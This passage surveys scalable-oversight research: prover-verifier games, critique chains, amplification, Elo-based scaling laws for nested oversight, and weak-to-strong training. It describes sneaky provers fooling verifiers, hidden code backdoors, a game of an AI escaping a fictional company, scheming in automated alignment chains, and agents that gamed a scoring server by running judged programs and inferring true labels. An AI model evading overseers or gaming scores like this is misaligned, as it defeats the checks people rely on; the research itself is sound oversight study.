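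Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover that was rewarded only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people who had 45 seconds to judge each one made more mistakes. In the prover-verifier game, by contrast, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. A pilot study with design flaws found that the sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot.

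The helpful prover was as easy to check as the original model and much more accurate, but less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid it by training one model only to solve problems and a second to translate the first model's solutions into a form that the verifier can check. The paper proves that the equilibria of this game are exactly the translators that are both faithful and checkable.

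The game worked when the verifier was smaller than the prover and had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation to train. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, perhaps because such a small model cannot check the solutions at all. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

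Both players need correct answers for training, so they cannot be trained on problems where nobody knows the answer. The method could still be useful there if a model trained to write checkable solutions to problems with known answers also writes them for problems without known answers, but these experiments did not test that.

### When another level helps

Checking a critique is easier than writing one if the critique reduces the task to a question the checker can settle independently, such as whether a program fails on a certain input. Some questions never become simpler in this way. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, where checking an answer may raise complex economic questions, which may in turn require predictions about the effects of climate change.

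When a critique reports no flaws, the checker has to reread everything to find out whether the critic missed something, which is as hard as the critic's own task. Meta-verification can therefore make verifiers more accurate about the flaws they report without making them better at finding flaws.

Even an easy check is worthless if the checker makes the same mistake as the critic. Wen and colleagues measured how often the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right answer after reading two earlier attempts:

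| Earlier attempts | Critique | Critique of critiques | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

When the attempts disagreed, the model did little better than a random choice between them, and when both were wrong it almost never recovered. This is partly because problems that produce two wrong attempts are harder than average, but each new level did no better than the one before. In the experiment where people checked Qwen's work, Wen and colleagues left out all the questions that the model always got wrong. A model's answer, critique and critique of the critique are most likely to share an error on those questions, so the experiment's gains may not extend to them.

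DeepSeek's design also makes shared errors likely, because the same model does both verification and meta-verification, and the generator starts as a copy of it. Suppose the verifier invents a flaw in 20 of 100 analyses, and the meta-verifier accepts 10% of invented flaws when tested on ones that people made up. If the two make unrelated mistakes, about 2 of the 20 will get through. But if the verifier invented the flaws because it learned a theorem incorrectly, and the meta-verifier has the same error, all 20 will get through. To detect this, developers would have to test the meta-verifier on flaws the verifier reported, with mathematicians deciding which are real.

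## Chains in which each model oversees a stronger one

A meta-verifier adds another check to a single piece of work. Developers could also arrange checks across generations of models, so that a model people trust helps them supervise a slightly stronger one, which then helps them supervise the next. Two designs from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, work this way. Both start with work that people can check unaided and aim to extend supervision to work that is too hard for anyone to check without help.

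### Helpers that answer and helpers that evaluate

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on puzzles like this one. Each of 64 numbered rooms has a sign giving the next room to walk to, and the task is to work out where someone who starts in room 5 ends up after 16 moves. A person can split this into two questions for the model. They first ask where eight moves from room 5 lead. If the model answers room 40, they then ask where eight moves from room 40 lead, and the second reply is the answer to the original question.

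The model learns to answer longer questions in stages:

1. At first it answers at random. The person can answer questions about two moves without help, by reading two signs, and the model learns to copy those answers.
2. The person then combines two of the model's two-move answers into an answer about four moves. The model trains on the combined answer until it can give it in one go.
3. Copies of the improved model answer four-move questions, so the person can now handle eight moves, and so on.

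The person doesn't have to take part every time, because a second model learns to imitate how they split questions and combine answers. In the experiments, a program stood in for the person. The second model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of the program's decisions, depending on the puzzle, whereas learning the puzzles directly from true answers took tens of millions of examples. The finished model answers questions without splitting them, and may use a completely different method.

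Christiano and colleagues also describe a more realistic task, comparing two designs for a public transport system. The person asks about each design's usefulness, cost and risks, and each question splits further. The question about cost, for example, splits into construction and maintenance. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how to weigh costs now against costs later, and the model is supposed to learn these from how the person combines its answers. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since each round only has to give the model something slightly better to imitate.

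In recursive reward modelling, the helpers evaluate work instead of answering subquestions. A person trains the first model by rating its output directly. The first model then helps the person rate a second model's output on a harder task, and the second model learns from those ratings by reinforcement learning. The second model then helps evaluate a third. In one example from Leike and colleagues, a model runs experiments and writes a research paper, and an earlier model checks whether the experiments were done correctly and reported accurately.

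The helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate, or the chain makes no progress. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose what to evaluate and another look for omissions, to avoid leaving part of the work unchecked. As the chain grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and must trust the helpers with more of the details.

Google DeepMind still plans to use methods of this kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls them amplified oversight. It describes taking any question that is too hard to supervise and reducing it to questions that people are assumed to be able to supervise.

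### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues compare the case for trusting such a chain to a mathematical proof by induction. People can make the first model trustworthy because they can check its work. If any model is trustworthy, a person can use its help to judge the next one well enough to make that one trustworthy too. It follows that every model in the chain is trustworthy, however long the chain is. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes a similar hope, which depends on any parts of the system that aren't learned, such as a search procedure, also preserving alignment.

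The argument fails if each step preserves good judgement only approximately. Suppose the model in the rooms puzzle answers questions about eight moves correctly 99% of the time. Answering a question about 16 moves takes two correct replies, so its accuracy there is about 98%. If the model learns to reproduce those mistakes, its accuracy on 32 moves will be about 96%. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each level.

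But errors had little chance to grow in their puzzles. The program that split the questions could look up basic facts, such as what a sign says, and the answers were always true. In the puzzle about distances in a network, it also rejected any proposed route whose first step was not a real connection. By contrast, someone comparing transport systems can look up a construction estimate, but not whether passengers will like the new routes.

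Helpers' mistakes can also reinforce themselves. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if developers update an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may grow with each round. Christiano's own list of possible failures, *Prize for probable problems*, includes amplification magnifying errors and failing to preserve corrigibility, which is roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it.

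In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a current version of the chain, in which AI agents do the safety research on their successors. The first agent gathers evidence that the second is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims, and the second does the same for the third. The researchers argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Training rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

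Even correct research can lead to a wrong conclusion, because studies can share a weakness just as judges can. If ten studies all rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that hides scheming, the chance that all ten miss the scheming is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that are correlated like this.

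Splitting the question may also leave parts that are hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one. The split is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this holds for safety research. Later work exposes mistakes in most sciences, but in safety research an overoptimistic verdict could lead developers to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the mistake.

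### The odds that every step succeeds

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues at MIT give each step in the chain a probability of success. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to evade it, and use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and the other model's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

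$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at a particular task, and every model has one as an overseer and another as an evader. Engels and colleagues assume that both follow the same three-part pattern as general ability increases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't do the task at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating rises linearly with general ability until the model has mastered the task and further ability adds nothing.

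They checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Models with little general ability played badly, play improved steadily with ability in the middle range, and models that had found the winning strategy could not improve further.

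In the chain, which they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If it succeeds, that model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and the chain works only if every step does. Let $g$ be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let $D$ be the final model's rating as an evader minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. If each extra point of general ability adds one point to both task ratings (a slope of 1), a chain of $n$ equal steps succeeds with probability

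$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - g + g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The term $D - g$ is the evader's advantage over an overseer of the same general ability, and $g/n$ is the extra advantage it gets from being one step ahead. The table shows the results for a general gap of 400.

| Steps | Each step, if $D = 0$ | Whole chain, if $D = 0$ | Each step, if $D = 400$ | Whole chain, if $D = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
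| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

When $D$ is 0, the task strongly favours overseers, and an overseer would beat a model of equal general ability 91% of the time. Replacing one large step with two smaller ones therefore makes each step much safer. But even a tiny step fails about 9% of the time, and with more than two steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller steps.

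When $D$ is 400, an overseer and an evader of equal general ability are evenly matched. Each overseer in the chain is weaker than the model it oversees, so it wins less than half the time however small the step, and every added step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. Splitting the gap into more steps therefore helps only if the task favours the overseer, and a slight advantage may not be enough. When $D$ is 300, the overseer has a 100-point advantage at equal ability, but one step still succeeds more often than two (15% against 13%).

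### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings by having language models play four games against each other, then calculated the best possible chain for each.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Predicted success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
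| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Both sides improve, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseers improve, escaping AIs hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win. In all four games, success rates generally fall as the gap widens.

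In Backdoor Code, the altered program had to pass its original tests and still give a wrong output on an input chosen by the saboteur. Stronger models more often produced sabotage that worked, but their working sabotage was no harder to detect than that of weaker models. Saboteurs' steep improvement may therefore level off once models can reliably write working backdoors, but the calculation assumes it will continue.

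The predictions for a 400-point gap also extend the fitted lines past every pairing the researchers tested, since the models' general ratings ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points. These ratings may partly measure style, because they came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer.

The games also differ considerably from real oversight. The models were prompted to deceive, and in Wargames a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. Playing an escaping AI in a story requires different skills from breaking out of a company's servers.

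Nobody ran a complete chain, and multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. If two steps each succeed 76% of the time, both succeed 58% of the time if independent, but the true figure could be from 52% to 76%, depending on how often they fail together. The formula also treats a model that loses one game to its overseer as fully trustworthy from then on. A model that passed with a small undetected flaw might be a worse overseer than its rating suggests.

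The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, but the calculation does show that developers would have to measure how often an overseer succeeds against a model of equal ability and how quickly that rate changes as the other model gets stronger. They would also need very high success rates. If every new generation of models required a new chain and each chain worked 90% of the time, at least one of the first seven chains would probably fail.

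### Whether the regress can end

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no chain of overseers could guarantee the safety of a general AI system that modifies itself. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property.

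*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal proof that no verifier can always tell safe programs from unsafe ones. Suppose such a verifier existed. An adversary could then write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code. The program misbehaves if the verdict is "safe" and behaves if it is "unsafe", so the verifier is wrong either way.

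Gumbau Mezquita applies this to a chain of supervisors. To judge everything a general system might do, a supervisor must be just as general, so Rice's theorem applies to the supervisor too. If the supervisor also modifies itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether it will still judge correctly after its next change. Adding another supervisor moves the problem up a level, and the top one remains unchecked.

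A weaker supervisor, such as a person or a smaller model, doesn't solve the problem either, because it can examine only some of the system's behaviour. For any fixed set of test inputs, a system could behave well on all of them and badly on others.

The mathematics is sound, but it rules out less than the argument suggests. Rice's theorem shows that no single method works for all programs, but developers only need to check the system they have built, and they can build one that is easier to check. The proof about the tower also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but developers can freeze an overseer's weights, as Kenton and colleagues did with the judge in their debate experiments.

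Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, so it always halts. Someone could in principle test it on every possible input, but an input of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has more than $10^{300}$ possible values. The researchers therefore suggest building systems from parts with proven properties, or filtering the outputs. A judge would examine each output before the system released it and replace anything unacceptable with a harmless default. The filter works for any system that is sure to halt, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is difficult to define. If the judge is fallible, the filter guarantees only that the judge approved every output.

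Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though the check may take impossibly long, but objects that the result does not cover what the system becomes after it modifies itself. Developers could stop the system after each change and check it again, though this would cause delays. Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question that no general theorem can settle.

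Statistics can partly answer that question without a proof about every input. If testers draw 3,000 cases at random from the work a system will do and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1 case in 1,000. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system can pass every test at every stage and still fail just outside the tests. But the system in the proof is built around tests known in advance. If testers choose cases at random after the system is built, it can reliably pass only if it seldom fails on such cases or can recognise when it is being tested.

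Some oversight methods include statistical limits of this kind. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a user accepts a model's answer only after it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If that limit were one half and the checks were independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 false claims would pass ten checks. The method also needs a limit on how often the user carries out a check incorrectly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies conformal methods to agents that take many actions in a row. These methods use cases with known outcomes to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on similar new cases below a chosen level.

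A statistical limit on a system's failure rate doesn't rule out rare disasters, since 3,000 tests would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million cases. Calculating the limit also requires someone to judge correctly whether the system failed each test. People can do this themselves near the start of a chain, but further up they have to rely on another model's judgement. If that model has the same blind spots as the system under test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

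## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Debate, critics and chains of overseers are ways of making a judge's verdicts more accurate. In weak-to-strong training, the verdicts can stay inaccurate, and researchers hope a stronger model will learn the task from them without learning all the mistakes.

### How the experiment works

Burns and colleagues designed the standard experiment in 2023. One of their data sets pairs science questions with proposed answers, and the model has to say whether each answer is right. The experiment has four steps:

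1. Researchers train a small model, the weak teacher, on half of the questions with their true labels.
2. The teacher labels the other half. These questions are new to it, so some of its labels are wrong.
3. A much larger model, the strong student, trains on the teacher's labels.
4. Another copy of the large model trains on true labels, and researchers compare all three models on a separate set of test questions.

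The comparison gives the performance gap recovered (PGR), with the teacher's score as the floor and the second copy's score as the ceiling.

The teacher represents people supervising a future model more capable than they are, and the student represents that model. The teacher's wrong labels represent the supervisors' mistakes. The copy of the student trained on true labels shows what the student could do if its supervisors made no mistakes. Using a small model in place of people makes the experiment quick to repeat and lets researchers choose how large the gap in ability is between teacher and student.

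### What the 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language data sets, on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred.

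| Task | PGR from training on the teacher's labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language data sets | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and above 0.4 for some small gaps | Teachers of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences |

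Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. However, the poor result on reward modelling is the most worrying, because RLHF depends on that task. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work badly for superhuman models without further techniques.

Some of the chess students did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. PGR does not show this because its baseline is the teacher's score, not the untrained student's.

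For chess, Burns and colleagues also tried a chain in which the smallest model's labels were used to train a somewhat larger model, whose labels were used to train a larger one still, with two intermediate models before the final student. This raised the PGR, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, chains helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. On those tasks, a wide gap in size between teacher and student had not lowered the PGR, so there was less to gain from smaller steps.

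In the extra training for reward modelling, the student learned to predict the text of the conversations, including both good and bad answers, without being told which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model had the same training.

### Letting the student disagree

The most successful change in 2023 was a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For a yes-or-no question $x$, let $f(x)$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ the teacher's. The loss is

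$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probability matches the target. The first target is the teacher's label. The second, $\hat f_t(x)$, is the student's own answer, rounded to "yes" (1) if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and "no" (0) otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much the student's own answer counts.

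The two terms together are equivalent to a single target, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is

$$0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$$

Training therefore raises the student's probability for "yes", even though the teacher's is only 0.3. With $\alpha = 0$, the target would be 0.3 and training would move the student towards the teacher's answer, "no".

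Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to its final value over the first fifth of training, so the student started by learning from the teacher alone. They also adjusted the threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which matched the balance of labels in their data. This adjustment is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers whose proportions someone can estimate.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it can only help if those predictions are right more often than the teacher's labels when the two disagree.

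### Better labels from debate

The strong model can also help the teacher before the teacher labels anything. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model debate whether a proposed answer was correct. One copy argued for the answer, the other argued against it and criticised the first argument, and the first replied. They then added the transcript to the question and trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher on the combined text, with true labels.

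Four teachers each read a different debate about the same question. The average of their predictions became the label for training the 14-billion-parameter student.

| | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Everyday reasoning | Preferred chat replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a teacher without debate | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Accuracy of the student trained on true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |
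| PGR, one teacher, no debate | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| PGR, one teacher with a debate | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| PGR, four teachers with the same debate | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| PGR, four teachers with different debates | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

A single debate helped only slightly. Most of the improvement came from averaging teachers that had read different debates, while averaging teachers that had read the same debate added little. Lang and colleagues infer that the improvement comes from the variety of arguments. Debate did better than consultancy. However, debates of more than three turns lowered the student's accuracy, apparently because the debaters handled long transcripts poorly.

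The PGR figures make these gains look larger than they are. The floor and ceiling are at most 3.9 percentage points apart, so debate improves accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points over training without it. On chat replies, even the student trained on true labels did hardly better than chance (about 50%), so the PGR of 0.70 there means little.

The confidence loss did not consistently help in these experiments, and it lowered the PGR on everyday reasoning from 0.30 to 0.17. The teacher was half the size of its student, so this result fits the 2023 finding that the loss helps mainly when the gap between teacher and student is wide.

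### Choosing among teachers

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, when several teachers are available, giving the most accurate ones the most weight can be the wrong choice, because a student doesn't inherit every kind of error. For example, a student that reads only typed essays can't learn a teacher's preference for neat handwriting.

For a student that fits a linear model to fixed features, they divide a teacher's error into a part the student can represent, $e_\parallel$, and a part it can't, $e_\perp$. The average squared errors are then

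$$\text{teacher} = \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student} = A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have after training on true labels. Suppose one teacher has an error of 3, all of which the student can represent, and another has an error of 5, of which the student can represent only 1. The second teacher is less accurate, but its student ends up with an error of $A+1$ instead of $A+3$.

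Unlabelled data can't show which teacher is better in this sense. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same teacher labels but different true answers. A student trained on the first teacher's labels is worse than that teacher in one case and better in the other. So some true labels are needed in general, though the number needed to choose the weights depends on the number of teachers, not on the size of the student's representation. These proofs don't cover training that updates all of a language model's weights, but they give a reason not to choose teachers by accuracy alone.

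### Keeping only the labels that are probably right

An alternative to choosing among teachers is to choose among one teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the teacher was right about 60% of the time, but not when its accuracy was 70% to 80%.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the teacher's internal activations at the end of an answer, instead of its stated confidence, to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The estimate comes from a small neural network, called a trust function, which researchers train on questions with known answers and then apply to the teacher's answers to other questions. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates.

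For general knowledge, they trained the trust function on one multiple-choice exam and used it on five others. For maths, they trained it on one collection of problems, used it on a harder collection, and tested the students on competition problems. For chess, they used different puzzles from the same collection. The table shows the percentage of test questions that students got right when each method used the same number of training examples.

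| Task, with teacher and student | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-0.6B to 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B to 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B to 14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-1B to 13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In most of these settings, trusted labels worked almost as well as true ones or better, but the OLMo chess student still scored 13 points lower than with true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a measure called recovery, which resembles PGR but uses the student's score before training as its floor instead of the teacher's score. In the general-knowledge row, the teacher scored 52.6%, so the 14-billion-parameter student would have a PGR of 0.78 before any training. Training on unfiltered labels would raise its PGR to 0.97,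 but recovery with those labels is only 87%, compared with 101% for trusted labels.

The researchers also tried keeping only the labels that two teachers agreed on. On general knowledge, this helped the larger OLMo students, but the three largest Qwen students did worse than with unfiltered labels.

A student can learn more from a weak teacher's labels than from true ones, mostly because of which examples are chosen. When the researchers kept the puzzles the trust function had picked but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the largest chess student scored 43.6%, close to the 44.1% it reached with the teacher's moves. The trust function tended to pick easier puzzles, but random puzzles of the same difficulty gave no such benefit for a student of this size. Also, a few of the teacher's "wrong" moves were good moves that the answer key didn't list. The score from training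 on true labels is therefore not a strict upper limit, since better-chosen examples can raise it.

#### Trust along a chain

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then made each chess student the teacher of a larger one, filtering the labels at every step. The final 14-billion-parameter student solved 48.2% of the puzzles. Training it directly on trusted labels gave 44.1% when the labels came from the smallest teacher and 46.1% when they came from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. A chain without filtering reached 39.1%, and training on true labels gave 40.0%.

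Adding steps to this chain did not reduce accuracy, although it did on the puzzles used to test iterated amplification. But the filter has to learn which of a particular teacher's activations go with right answers, which requires puzzles with known solutions. The result is encouraging for tasks where such puzzles are plentiful, but it doesn't show that trust can extend to work nobody can check. Trust functions also became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

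A small set of true labels from the new task can help decide how strict the filter should be. If $\hat r$ is the share of wrong labels among $n$ checked ones that pass a given threshold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share is no more than

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If 15 of 500 checked labels are wrong, the true error rate is below 8.5% with 95% confidence. In one test, a 10% limit on the error rate left about 16% of the labels for training. The formula assumes a threshold chosen in advance, so searching through many thresholds for one that passes weakens the guarantee.

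### Nine automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to get AI agents to discover better methods by themselves. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. On this kind of task, the 2023 students had recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

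Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The best reached a PGR of 0.23 on test data from both familiar and unfamiliar sources. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, proposing ideas, writing code, training models and sharing their results on a forum. They couldn't see the true labels, but could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five more days, or 800 hours of work across all nine agents, their best method reached 0.97. The total cost was about $18,000.

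Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study. Giving them a fixed workflow made them less successful, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before running a full experiment.

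The comparison with the two researchers is unfair because the agents worked for many more hours and could submit as many predictions as they liked. An agent could train the same model from many random starting points and keep whichever version happened to do best on the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. The 0.97 therefore probably overestimates how well the method would do on new questions.

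#### The posterior-label method

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher's label as evidence about the answer instead of as the answer itself. It has four stages:

1. The untrained student compares the two chatbot answers several times, with different instructions and in both orders. Its average preference gives a starting probability that answer A is better.
2. A statistical model estimates how often the teacher is wrong in cases like this one. It takes into account how confident the teacher is, how steady the student's preference is and whether the two agree.
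3. Bayes' rule combines the two into a new probability, which replaces the teacher's label.
4. The student trains on the new labels. Its improved predictions then go into another estimate of the teacher's errors, and the method repeats the training with the updated labels.

If $y$ is the better answer and $w$ is the teacher's label, the third stage uses

$$P(y \mid w) \propto P(w \mid y)\,P(y)$$

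Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 0.8, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time in such cases, the probability that A is better is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

so the new label still favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.31 and the label favours B.

Because no true labels are available, the method estimates the teacher's error rates by finding the rates that would make the teacher's labels most likely, given the student's preferences. Like the confidence loss, it lets the student overrule the teacher, but it adjusts how readily this happens from case to case. It also shares the confidence loss's weakness, because if the student is confidently wrong, the method will tend to treat the teacher's disagreement as an error.

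#### Whether the methods transfer

The researchers tested whether two of the methods worked on new data, adjusting only their settings. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging maths solutions and 0.47 at judging programs, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The other reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on programs. It relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code.

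In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the posterior-label method improved accuracy on held-out preference data by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Sonnet's initial preferences between the two answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect this was because the model had to choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first. That is plausible, but they had not tested it, and this was the only attempt at production scale. So there is good evidence that agents can find methods that suit a particular pair of small models, but little evidence so far that those methods improve large ones.

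The agents also found ways to score without solving the task. For example, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or worked out the true labels from changes in the server's replies. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected this.

### Why the real problem is harder to grade

The agents could improve quickly because the server had the true labels, so they could see from the score when an idea failed. If people were supervising a model on work they couldn't judge, nobody could calculate a PGR, and a method that recovered nearly the whole gap might be hard to tell from one that made the student worse. The method that failed on programs had looked good on chat and maths, and only true labels for the programs revealed the failure.

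Human researchers also use true labels to guide their work. Burns and colleagues checked their students against them many times while developing their methods, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks aside until later. True labels also make it easier to decide when to stop training. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy was highest gave a PGR about 0.1 higher than stopping according to the teacher's labels.

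Developers have no label for whether a deployed model will do something harmful, and they can't get one by letting it try. Bowkis and colleagues point out that safety research has to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and that someone then has to judge how informative these are. Automated research is easiest when nobody has to make that judgement during the search. This was the case in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* and in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which used benchmarks chosen in advance to determine whether a fix had worked.

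Anthropic says it chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because the problem has a single objective score, and that most alignment problems are harder to score. It hopes that a method that works across many gradable tasks could later train models to evaluate vaguer ones, such as planning a research project. The transfer results so far are too mixed to rely on this happening.

The strong models in these experiments may also have had an unrealistic advantage. Their pretraining data contained a great deal of human writing, including correct answers to questions much like those in the tests. A model with knowledge beyond people's may have acquired some of it in other ways, and weak labels may be less able to bring that knowledge out. Burns and colleagues partly tested this with image models pretrained without labels. A strong model trained on labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier that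 was right 56.6% of the time, reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels. That is a PGR of about 0.42, so prior exposure to labelled answers can't fully explain what students recover.

The teacher's mistakes may also be unrealistic. A small language model's errors are surprisingly hard for large models to imitate, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. A student trained on human labels could then fit them almost perfectly by predicting its supervisors' judgements, including the wrong ones.

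## When a student corrects its teacher's errors and when it copies them

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 customer reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 700 right. A student trains on the labels without knowing which 300 are wrong. If the errors are random, no simple rule predicts them, so the best simple rule the student can learn is the correct one, which matches 700 of the labels. The student can then classify nearly all the reviews correctly, including those its teacher got wrong.

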